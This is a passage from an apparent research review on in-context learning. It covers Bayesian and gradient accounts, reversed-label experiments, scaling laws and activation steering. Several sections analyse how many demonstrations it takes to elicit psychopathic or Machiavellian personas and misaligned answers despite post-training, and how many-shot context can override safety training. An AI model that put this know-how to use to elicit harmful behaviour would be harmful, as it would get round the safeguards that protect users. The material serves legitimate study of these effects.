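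The most direct control comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, who kept every label in a prompt in place and changed the sentence before one of them. For example, "foo" might follow a complaint instead of a compliment. This lowered the log-odds of the original answer by 2.87, while substituting a different sentence of the same class changed them by only 0.08. A model that just repeated frequent or recent labels would not have responded to the change, because the labels were the same in both prompts.

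Gao and Gao transferred internal vectors between such prompts and worked out how three models with three to four billion parameters do this. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the question, later heads find the labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them. So the models copy labels, but they use the mapping to choose which one.

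### What the theories predict

The Bayesian and gradient accounts both predict that normal labels are the easiest to learn, arbitrary labels are harder, and reversed labels are the hardest. The model starts out favouring the normal labels, neutral about the arbitrary ones, and against the reversed ones. Kossen and colleagues found this order, which supports the idea that context adjusts a starting preference but doesn't favour either account.

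The number of demonstrations is more informative. A gradient step that averages over the demonstrations would be about as large after one as after eight, but most of the models in the table above moved much further with eight. A summed step, accumulating Bayesian evidence, or a softmax version in which demonstrations compete with the rest of the context for attention would fit better. The softmax version also predicts a plateau like the one Kossen and colleagues saw, while Gemini's eventual recovery fits Bayesian accumulation better.

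Gao and Gao provide the most detailed evidence on model size. They gave four Qwen3 models prompts with 12 demonstrations, once with normal word labels and once with the same labels reversed, and measured the log-odds of the answer that the demonstrations supported. Half the sum of the two results measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the effect of the label words' meaning.

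| Model | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

As model size increased, expectations about the words grew stronger, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster. The Bayesian account predicts this if larger models extract more evidence from each example. The gradient account could explain an effect of size through depth, since each additional layer can perform another step of gradient descent. But the 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, and the 8B model followed the reversed labels much more strongly, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

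In the instruction-tuned 4B model, both parts were about 2.5 times as large and their ratio was almost unchanged. The log-odds with reversed labels were therefore about 0.55, slightly higher than before tuning. Unlike the tuning of PaLM, this post-training did not make the model worse at following reversed labels.

Gao and Gao report finding a lookup, with no step that resembles a gradient update. But one gradient step from weights of zero is also a kind of lookup, because it adds up the demonstrations' labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the question. The two differ once the model already favors some labels before seeing the demonstrations. A gradient step then adds up errors instead of labels, so a reversed label should have more effect than a normal one, whereas a pure lookup would give both the same effect.

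*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on reversed labels, using Gemma 2 27B and a puzzle that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" reversed, the model did very poorly from demonstrations alone and much better after fine-tuning. If the two methods were equivalent, they should have worked equally well. The model did best when it was fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations. This task is harder than judging a film review, because the model has to solve the puzzle before it can reverse the answer.

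Bornschein and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, so fine-tuning with a weaker setting might still have imitated the effect of context. But on this task, fine-tuning could override what the model had learned in training, while demonstrations largely failed to do so.

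## How many demonstrations it takes to change behaviour

The reversed-label experiments showed that context can override training, but the number of demonstrations needed varied widely between models and tasks. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how behaviour changes with each additional demonstration. Bigelow and colleagues later developed a formula for the crossover, the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the competing one.

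### A learning curve from Bayes' rule

Suppose a model weighs several tasks that its context might be demonstrating. Task $m$ has a prior $\rho_m$ and gives each demonstration the probability $P_m$. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability of $n$ of them under that task is $P_m^n$, so the task's posterior is proportional to $\rho_mP_m^n$. To predict the next demonstration, the model averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors:

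$$p_{n+1}=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the curve describes average behaviour. Real demonstrations vary in length and in how much they reveal, and Arora and colleagues allow for this by multiplying $n$ by a fitted constant $K$, which they call the efficiency. With one demonstrated task (marked +) and one alternative (marked −), the curve becomes

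$$p_{n+1}=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 1% and gives each demonstration a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.3 under the alternative. If $K$ is 1, each demonstration triples the odds of the demonstrated task. The probability of the next demonstrated answer is 0.31 at the start, 0.57 after four demonstrations and 0.89 after eight. If $K$ is 0.5, it takes eight demonstrations to reach 0.57 and sixteen to reach 0.89.

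The result is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $P^+$. A lower prior delays the rise without making it less steep or lowering the ceiling. If post-training changes only the prior, then enough demonstrations should fully restore the old behaviour.

### How well the curve fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the curve on small transformers they trained on GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues. They compared the curve with three others that don't come from Bayes' rule. The first was a power law, in which the model's loss falls towards a floor in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. The second was a bounded power law, which stays finite when there are no demonstrations. The third was a logistic curve that uses the logarithm of $n$, so each additional demonstration counts for less.

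When the researchers fitted each curve to all the data, the four were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability. They then fitted only the first part of each learning curve and predicted the rest. These are the errors as a fraction of the average probability, averaged over models of five depths:

| Share of the data used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
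|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian curve predicted best from very little data, when a forecast is most useful, but its lead over the power law was gone once 10% of the data was available. The lead also depended on a simplification. The full Bayesian formula needs 31 constants to describe GINC's five sources. Arora and colleagues reduced this to 16, about the same as the power law's 15, by assuming that many of the probabilities are equal. With all 31 constants, the Bayesian curve's error at 5% of the data was 0.182, the largest of any curve.

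Arora and colleagues also fitted the curves to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tests of reasoning, personality and safety. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They acknowledge that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove it, because other curves fit equally well.

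### What fine-tuning changes

The advantage of the Bayesian curve is that its constants have a meaning, so they can show what fine-tuning did to a model. The researchers could partly check these constants on GINC. The five sources were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal. Longer demonstrations, which contain more information, also had a higher fitted efficiency.

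Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on just one of the five sources. With enough data, the prior shifted abruptly to that source, though larger models needed more. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Larger amounts also reduced the probability per example for the other sources, so the models became worse at those tasks even after many demonstrations.

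Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred output in each pair more probable relative to the other, had broader effects. It lowered the probability per example for every source, including the preferred source. However, the constants are harder to trust after fine-tuning. The Bayesian curve's average error rose from 0.028 before fine-tuning to 0.070 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO. The other curves' errors rose by similar amounts but stayed slightly lower.

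To see whether the same thing happens in a real assistant, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Their persona tests measured whether the model would make statements such as that social norms are arbitrary and shouldn't stop it from pursuing its goals. Post-training lowered the prior probability of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic answers, but with enough demonstrations their posterior probability still rose to nearly 1. They concluded that post-training had changed only the prior, possibly because it uses much less computation than pretraining.

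Their own fitted constants don't support the word "only". Efficiency fell from 0.160 to 0.067 for the Machiavellian persona, from 0.109 to 0.026 for the narcissistic one and from 0.155 to 0.064 for the psychopathic one. The probability per example rose from between 0.53 and 0.63 to at least 0.98. A lower efficiency doesn't necessarily mean slower learning, because the evidence from each demonstration is

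$$K\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

and the probabilities changed too. Still, post-training clearly changed more than the starting point. On harmful requests, it also lowered the fitted ceiling, from 0.85 to 0.39. What the comparison does support is that the unwanted personas remained learnable from context after post-training had made them improbable. Other researchers have also found that large numbers of demonstrations can override safety training.

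### Activation steering as a change of prior

The prior adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, regardless of context length. Anything else that adds a constant amount would therefore act like a change of prior, and Bigelow and colleagues argue that activation steering does this.

To steer a model towards a persona, researchers first run it on questions followed by answers that match the persona, then on the same kind of questions followed by the opposite answers. They average the model's internal vectors at one layer in each case, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector $d$. While the model is answering, they multiply $d$ by a strength $m$ and add it to the model's internal vector to make the persona more likely, or subtract it to make the persona less likely.

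Suppose the log-odds of the persona depend linearly on the internal vector $v$, so that they equal $w^{\top}v$ plus a constant. Steering changes $v$ to $v+md$ and the log-odds by

$$w^{\top}(v+md)-w^{\top}v=m\,(w^{\top}d)=a\,m$$

where $a$ is the constant $w^{\top}d$. The change doesn't depend on $v$, so it is the same whatever the context contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model, in which steering multiplies the probability of each token by an exponential factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by such a factor means adding a fixed amount.

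Bigelow and colleagues combine steering with the prior and the demonstrations:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the demonstrated behaviour, $c'$ is everything else, $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The constant $\gamma$ is the evidence from the first demonstration, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly later ones lose their influence. The crossover comes where the log-odds are zero:

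$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### Sixteen demonstrations or sixty-four

Suppose there is no steering, $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The log-odds are then $-4+\sqrt N$, so the crossover comes at 16 demonstrations. The next table also shows what happens with a lower prior, and with evidence that accumulates at a constant rate:

| Demonstrations | $b=-4$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $b=-8$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $b=-4$, $\alpha=0$ |
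|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.02 | over 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |
| 144 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Changing $b$ from −4 to −8 makes the behaviour more than 50 times rarer before any demonstrations, but only quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach the crossover. Steering away from the behaviour can have the same effect as lowering the prior. If $a$ is 2, steering at strength −2 moves the crossover from 16 to 64 demonstrations, and steering at strength +1 moves it from 16 to 4.

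In Wolf and colleagues' bounds, the length of text needed to elicit a behaviour grows with the logarithm of how improbable training made that behaviour. In this example, it grows with the square of that logarithm, so a low prior protects against the behaviour better than their bounds suggest. The protection is still weak if someone can easily add demonstrations.

### What the slower growth concedes

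An ideal Bayesian would have an $\alpha$ of zero if the demonstrations were independent and equally informative, because each one would add the same amount to the log-odds. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the first demonstration adds 1, the sixteenth adds 0.13 and the sixty-fourth adds 0.06. Bigelow and colleagues didn't derive this slowdown from Bayes' rule. They took it from earlier measurements in which the loss on the $n$-th demonstration exceeds its floor by about $A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding this up over $N$ demonstrations gives approximately

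$$\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

which is the last term of their formula, with $\gamma=A/(1-\alpha)$.

A Bayesian learner could also learn less from later demonstrations if they overlapped. After ten statements about manipulating colleagues, an eleventh adds little information about the speaker. In that case $\alpha$ should depend on how similar the demonstrations are, but in the formula it is fitted to the model's behaviour. The slowdown could equally occur because demonstrations compete for attention, as in the softmax version of the gradient account. The formula therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the evidence, but not to calculate how much evidence the context provides.

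Arora and colleagues' results also suggest that evidence accumulates more slowly than $N$ on persona tests. Their Bayesian curve assumes that evidence accumulates at a constant rate, while their logistic curve gives later demonstrations less influence. The logistic curve fitted better in 20 of 21 cases across seven models and three personas, although it also had slightly more constants to adjust.

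If $\alpha$ is below 1, the evidence grows without limit despite the slowdown, so enough context eventually overcomes any finite prior from training. This prediction holds only if the evidence never levels off, and an experiment with 128 demonstrations can't establish what would happen after thousands.

### Tests with personas and reversed labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using persona questions like those of Arora and colleagues. They chose the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, plus one that endorses moral nihilism and one that believes life has no meaning. Each persona answered "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model couldn't match it by repeating one word. The contexts contained up to 128 demonstrations, and they averaged the results over 100 random selections at each length.

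For each persona, they fitted the four constants to results from many combinations of context length and steering strength. As predicted, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the whole curve to the left or right. Predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Predicted and measured values for the crossover had a correlation of 0.97.

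The results were similar for two other models, and for reversed labels:

| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits with a high prior | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reversed sentiment labels | 0.96 |

In the reversed-label test, the demonstrations classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but consistently replaced each correct label with another. Llama needed considerably more demonstrations to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona. The formula can represent this as a lower prior or as weaker evidence from each demonstration.

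These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was easier than "held-out" might suggest. In each round, the researchers withheld the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the formula to the rest. The fit therefore used results at every context length, usually from strengths on both sides of the gap. The correlations are good evidence that steering and demonstrations have additive effects on the log-odds, but they don't show that the formula can predict the effect of a hundred demonstrations from the effect of five. The model also adopted the personas quickly, so many of the results were close to 1, and long flat stretches make a high correlation easier to achieve.

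The effect of steering followed the formula only at moderate strengths, between about −3 and 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the model's answers moved towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many demonstrations. Steering was effective at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect on one other model, Phi-4-mini. A real change of prior wouldn't have these limits, so steering is only approximately equivalent to one, and only at moderate strengths in some models.

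Even so, the steering results fill a gap left by Yan and colleagues, who hadn't tested whether changing Llama's internal mixture of personas changes its answers. Bigelow and colleagues steered the same model at layer 12, one of the layers where Yan and colleagues' results held. Changing the internal state there changed the answers by roughly the amount the formula predicted.

### More than two possibilities, and less orderly text

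The formula divides behaviour into the demonstrated kind and everything else. This works well for "yes" and "no", but a model can abandon its old behaviour without adopting the new one. For example, when Krishna Kumar rotated four news labels, Llama's accuracy fell sharply, but few of its answers followed the rotation. A single log-odds value can't distinguish a confused model from one partway to the new rule.

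In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of formula to a task with two competing patterns. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one in that arrangement, and had it predict a neighbouring word. As they mixed in more text from the ring, the crossover for the grid came later, as expected if the two patterns were competing.

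They also found a lower prior for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16, and attributed the difference to the grid's complexity. However, their formula describes the two priors with two constants, a baseline and a complexity penalty, so it could fit any pair of priors exactly. Anything else that made the grid harder would have produced the same result, so testing the complexity explanation would require at least a third arrangement.

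Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked for the cause of the S-shaped curve inside the model. When the context mixed the two patterns equally, the model's internal vectors contained a recognisable grid and ring, in separate directions. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors moved the predictions towards the grid. But this worked less well for connections the model hadn't seen in its context, so copying recent word pairs probably mattered too. The researchers conclude that the model both infers the overall pattern and copies local transitions. An S-shaped learning curve is therefore compatible with more than one mechanism, even when the Bayesian formula fits it well.

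Ordinary text is even less regular. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories one sentence at a time and rate how happy, sad or frightening each story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so the number of sentences couldn't predict them. Steering still shifted the ratings in the expected direction. The idea of a prior plus evidence may therefore apply to ordinary text, but $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ can't describe evidence that varies so much from one sentence to the next. It works for persona demonstrations because they all support the same persona and are about equally informative.

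### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are now far from the most capable, but two tests suggest that the curves also describe larger models. Bigelow and colleagues repeated the persona tests on Llama 3.1 70B and again found a correlation of 0.98, though the model began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian curve closely fitted Llama 3.1 405B on the persona tests, with errors between 0.8% and 1.5% of the average probability.

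Larger models also seem to learn more from demonstrations when the input is an image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters on images that conflict with what the models learned to expect. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. But the demonstrations helped the models give correct answers, so the result may not extend to behaviour that post-training discourages.

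Larger models can also be less responsive to context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how often models follow a belief that someone expresses in the context, including false ones. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to follow such beliefs less often, while Qwen3 models followed them at a consistently high rate. As models grow, they may become more responsive to demonstrations but less responsive to stated beliefs, perhaps because a demonstration shows a model how it is supposed to answer, while a stated belief is a claim it can compare with what it knows.

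The results hardest to reconcile with the formula come from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave several commercial and open models examples of bad advice on one topic, then asked about unrelated topics. With eight examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue than when it presented the same advice as documents, which had almost no effect. How much evidence a demonstration provides therefore depends on how the prompt presents it, so $\gamma$ isn't determined by the model and the behaviour alone.

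In Gemini, financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. With more, the effect weakened because the model refused more often. The formula can't produce this pattern, because each demonstration can only raise the log-odds when $\gamma$ is positive. A Bayesian account could explain it if the additional examples were also evidence that the context was an attempt at manipulation, but that would require at least a third hypothesis.

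Liu and colleagues found that demonstrations had no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and no consistent effect on several smaller open models even with 128 examples. These results show that more demonstrations don't always bring a model closer to an unwanted behaviour. They don't refute the claim that context overrides training, because the researchers measured whether the behaviour spread to unrelated questions, which is a stricter test than whether a model repeats it on the same kind of question.

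### Training a model to discount demonstrations

Post-training could raise the crossover by making demonstrations weaker evidence, as well as by lowering the prior. In the earlier example, with $b$ at −4 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, halving $\gamma$ moves the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 64, the same as doubling the prior disadvantage. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.75 instead moves it to 256. If training made the evidence level off completely, there might be no crossover at any context length.

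Some evidence suggests that training can do this. Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned PaLM models followed reversed labels less often than the original models, and post-training lowered the efficiency of Llama 3.1 8B on all three of Arora and colleagues' persona tests. But Gao and Gao found that post-training barely changed the balance between demonstrations and word meanings in Qwen3 4B. The effect therefore seems to depend on the training, and Arora and colleagues' result for one Llama model doesn't show that post-training in general can change only the prior.

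Training a model to treat all demonstrations as weaker evidence would also make it worse at learning legitimate tasks from its context. It would be more useful to train it to discount some demonstrations and follow others. Liu and colleagues found that at least some models already give the same text very different weight depending on whether it is presented as behaviour to continue or as documents to consult. For such a model, the crossover number for even one behaviour depends on how the demonstrations are presented.

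## Whether models update as probability theory requires

The Bayesian formulas in the previous section fit models' behaviour well, but some formulas unrelated to Bayes' rule fit about as well. A more demanding test is to let a model continue a text on its own. Text that a model generates from its own beliefs contains no new information about the world, so if the model follows Bayes' rule, reading that text shouldn't change its beliefs on average.

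### Why self-generated text should cancel out

Let $c$ be a hypothesis, for example that the speaker is boastful, and let $x$ be the text so far. The model samples the next piece of text $Y$ from its own predictions, adds it to the context and updates. Averaged over everything it might have sampled, the new probability of $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(c\mid x,Y)\big]=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

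$$=\sum_y p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)$$

The first line weights each possible posterior by the probability of the text that leads to it. The second line turns each product into a joint probability, and summing these over every $y$ gives the original probability of $c$. This is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

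Individual runs can still move a long way. Pólya's urn is an example. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After one draw, the red share is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. After two, it is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The average across possible runs is always 1/2, but in each run the red share eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

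The urn's draw probabilities are also exact Bayesian predictions. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. The observer should give heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss, which is also the share of red balls in the urn after $k$ red draws out of $n$. Drawing from the urn is therefore equivalent to having a Bayesian model generate coin tosses and learn from them.

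The martingale property limits how often self-generated text can make an unlikely belief probable. Suppose a Bayesian model initially gives a boastful persona a probability of 1%, and we stop each run as soon as that probability reaches 50%. At most 2% of runs can reach 50%, because otherwise the average final probability across all runs would exceed 1%, which the property rules out.

All this assumes that the model samples from its actual predictions. Many systems favour the most probable tokens instead, which is like drawing the more common colour from the urn more often than its share justifies. That colour's share would then rise on average.

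### The same result for training

Training a model on its own samples has a similar property. Fine-tuning on a text changes the weights $W$ in the direction that raises the text's log-probability. Averaged over the model's own samples, that direction is

$$\sum_y p_W(y)\,\nabla_W\log p_W(y)=\sum_y\nabla_W\,p_W(y)=\nabla_W 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8, and its only weight is the log-odds of "yes". Training on a sampled "yes" raises the weight by 0.2 times the learning rate, and training on a sampled "no" lowers it by 0.8 times the learning rate. "Yes" comes up four times as often, so the changes cancel on average.

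The average probability changes slightly because probability isn't proportional to log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls by less than 0.0001 per step. This effect disappears in von Oswald and colleagues' linear construction. If the answers in the context are the small model's own predictions, every error is zero and the gradient step changes nothing.

In their ideal forms, neither the Bayesian account nor the gradient account predicts that self-generated text alone will shift a model's beliefs in one direction on average. If models do drift in a consistent direction as they continue from their own output, something else must be causing it, such as the sampling method or errors in how they update.

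### The first refutation of exact Bayesian updating

A model's predictions of individual answers should also form a martingale if it treats the answers as independent draws from one unknown source. Statisticians call such data exchangeable because their order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gave language models exchangeable data, let them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model.

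They used two statistics to test the martingale property. If $Z_j$ is the $j$-th value in the sequence and the model has been given $n$ values, the property implies that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{n+k}]=\mathbb{E}[Z_{n+1}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{j+k+1}-Z_{j+1})\,Z_j\big]=0$$

The first condition means that the average generated value stays the same along the run. The second means that a value is as strongly related to distant later values as to the next one. A third statistic measured how much estimates of the source varied between runs. This variation should decrease as the model sees more data.

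The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These were the main results for the two martingale conditions:

| Data | Values given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models consistent with the reference; GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
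| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Violations by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the reference with other settings of the normal distribution. On the third statistic, uncertainty fell more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would in a Bayesian model, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian behavior.

An unusual prior probably doesn't explain these failures. With 50 tosses in the context, replacing the reference model's prior with a very different one barely changed the range of acceptable results. But even a good approximation can fail over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 63% of 100-step runs will contain an error, so Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short runs and removed outliers. Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models, but not a rough approximation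 to it.

### Drift that levels off

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in the context. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

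The drift lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78%, when the model answered each question once, to 50% for the answers it settled on. A stable average therefore does not guarantee that the model has settled on the belief it started with. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also reduced the drift.

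Even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction can violate the property slightly. According to *Position* (2025), the predictions of such networks narrowed a little over the first few steps of reading their own output, then stabilised.

### Exact posteriors in small transformers

Averaging over the possible sources, as in Xie and colleagues' account, gives the lowest possible expected loss in next-token training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates the proof. It applies to any kind of network but doesn't show that a particular network will reach this optimum.

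To test whether transformers update as probability theory requires, researchers trained one with 2.7 million parameters on random one-to-one pairings of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Given a new input after 15 pairs, a Bayesian predictor assigns a probability of 1/5 to each of the five unused outputs and zero to the others. Training used only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the network couldn't have memorised them all. Its predictions for new inputs differed from the exact posterior by about 0.001 bits on average. The difference was smaller on sequences from hidden Markov models.

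The network's design mattered for a third task, recalling the partner of a given item from 16 pairs. The transformer got every answer right and a state-space model got 97.8% right, while an LSTM did no better than chance. The LSTMs' success on GINC therefore doesn't extend to tasks that require looking up a specific earlier item.

Feder and Urbanke showed that a transformer can also learn the right prior. They trained one network on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On new coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Two exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors differed by 2.290 bits.

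These experiments show that transformers can implement Bayesian updating very accurately. But the researchers knew the sources and the prior, and tested the networks mostly on data like the training data. Language models learn from text whose sources nobody can list, so they may not update as accurately.

### How language models weigh evidence

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) required five models to state their beliefs as probabilities in two tasks. In one, the prompt described eight invented classes of protein, gave a prior for each, and specified how likely each experimental result was. The model chose up to six experiments and updated its probabilities after each result. The other was a game of twenty questions about animals. Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged from the correct posterior on both tasks. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability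 more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did.

Reasoning closed most of the gap in the three models that supported it. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the output of a simulation it couldn't run, but with access to Python it came close to the correct posterior. These results are encouraging for using models to analyse data, but they give little support to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because the models applied Bayes' rule as a written calculation and that account is about what happens as a model reads.

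The same evidence also moves some models much further than others. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 published results bearing on a biological hypothesis and recorded how much each result changed the model's stated log-odds. They then measured the slope, which is how much the actual odds of the hypothesis being true changed for each unit of that update. A slope of 1 would mean the updates were the right size on average.

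Every model overreacted. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, so when its stated odds rose tenfold, the actual odds rose by only about 35%. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were higher but still significantly below 1. Some models also gave earlier evidence more weight than later evidence, although the order should have made no difference.

The form of the evidence also affects how models update. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a list of coin tosses or just the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses to see how much weight the models gave the old ones. A Bayesian observer should give 64 old tosses four times as much weight as 16 new ones.

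When given a list of 64 tosses, the models updated as if they had seen only 20 to 53. When given a summary of the same tosses, they updated as if they had seen anywhere from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first reasoned in writing and stated the counts, they updated as if they had seen between 58 and 67 tosses, whether given the list or the summary.

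Li and colleagues also found that a model can give the same answer in two cases but respond differently to new evidence. In the two models with eight billion parameters, a steering vector could produce the same prediction as a list of tosses. Sixteen new tosses undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of similar length did not. Bigelow and colleagues' comparison of steering with a change of prior may therefore describe a model's current answer better than how easily new evidence changes that answer.

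### Training models to update correctly

Fine-tuning can correct much of this. When Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward for accurate probabilities, its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, which was no longer significantly different from 1.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training for a flight-recommendation task, in which the model sees which of three flights a user picks in each round and has to work out the user's preferences. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, and another from the users' actual choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to chance.

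Some of this advantage is expected, because the score measures agreement with the program and the first model had trained on the program's recommendations. But the first model's internal vectors also contained a more accurate estimate of the user's preferences. When the researchers transferred these estimates to the second model, it agreed with the program more often, though still less than the first model did. Imitating the program probably helps because its recommendations are the best guesses the evidence allows, whereas a user's actual choice may depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed.

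So pretraining doesn't reliably produce accurate updating in language models, but further training on a specific task can.

### Inference or copying

A model could also appear to update its beliefs when it is only repeating patterns from its context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked for evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does more than this in the task where it reads words arranged in a grid or a ring. They took the internal vector at the last word of a grid sequence and put it into a ring sequence that ended in the same word. The model's predictions then favoured the word's neighbours in the grid, even for connections that had not appeared in the ring sequence.

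Copying from the ring sequence can't explain this. However, the grid sequence may have contained those connections, and the transferred vector could then have carried what the model copied from it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it first seems.

Bayesian inference and copying sometimes make the same predictions. In Pólya's urn, each draw amounts to copying a random earlier draw, unless it picks one of the two starting balls, and the resulting predictions are also exactly Bayesian. A perfect score on the martingale test therefore couldn't rule out copying.

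### Bayesian on average, or under other assumptions

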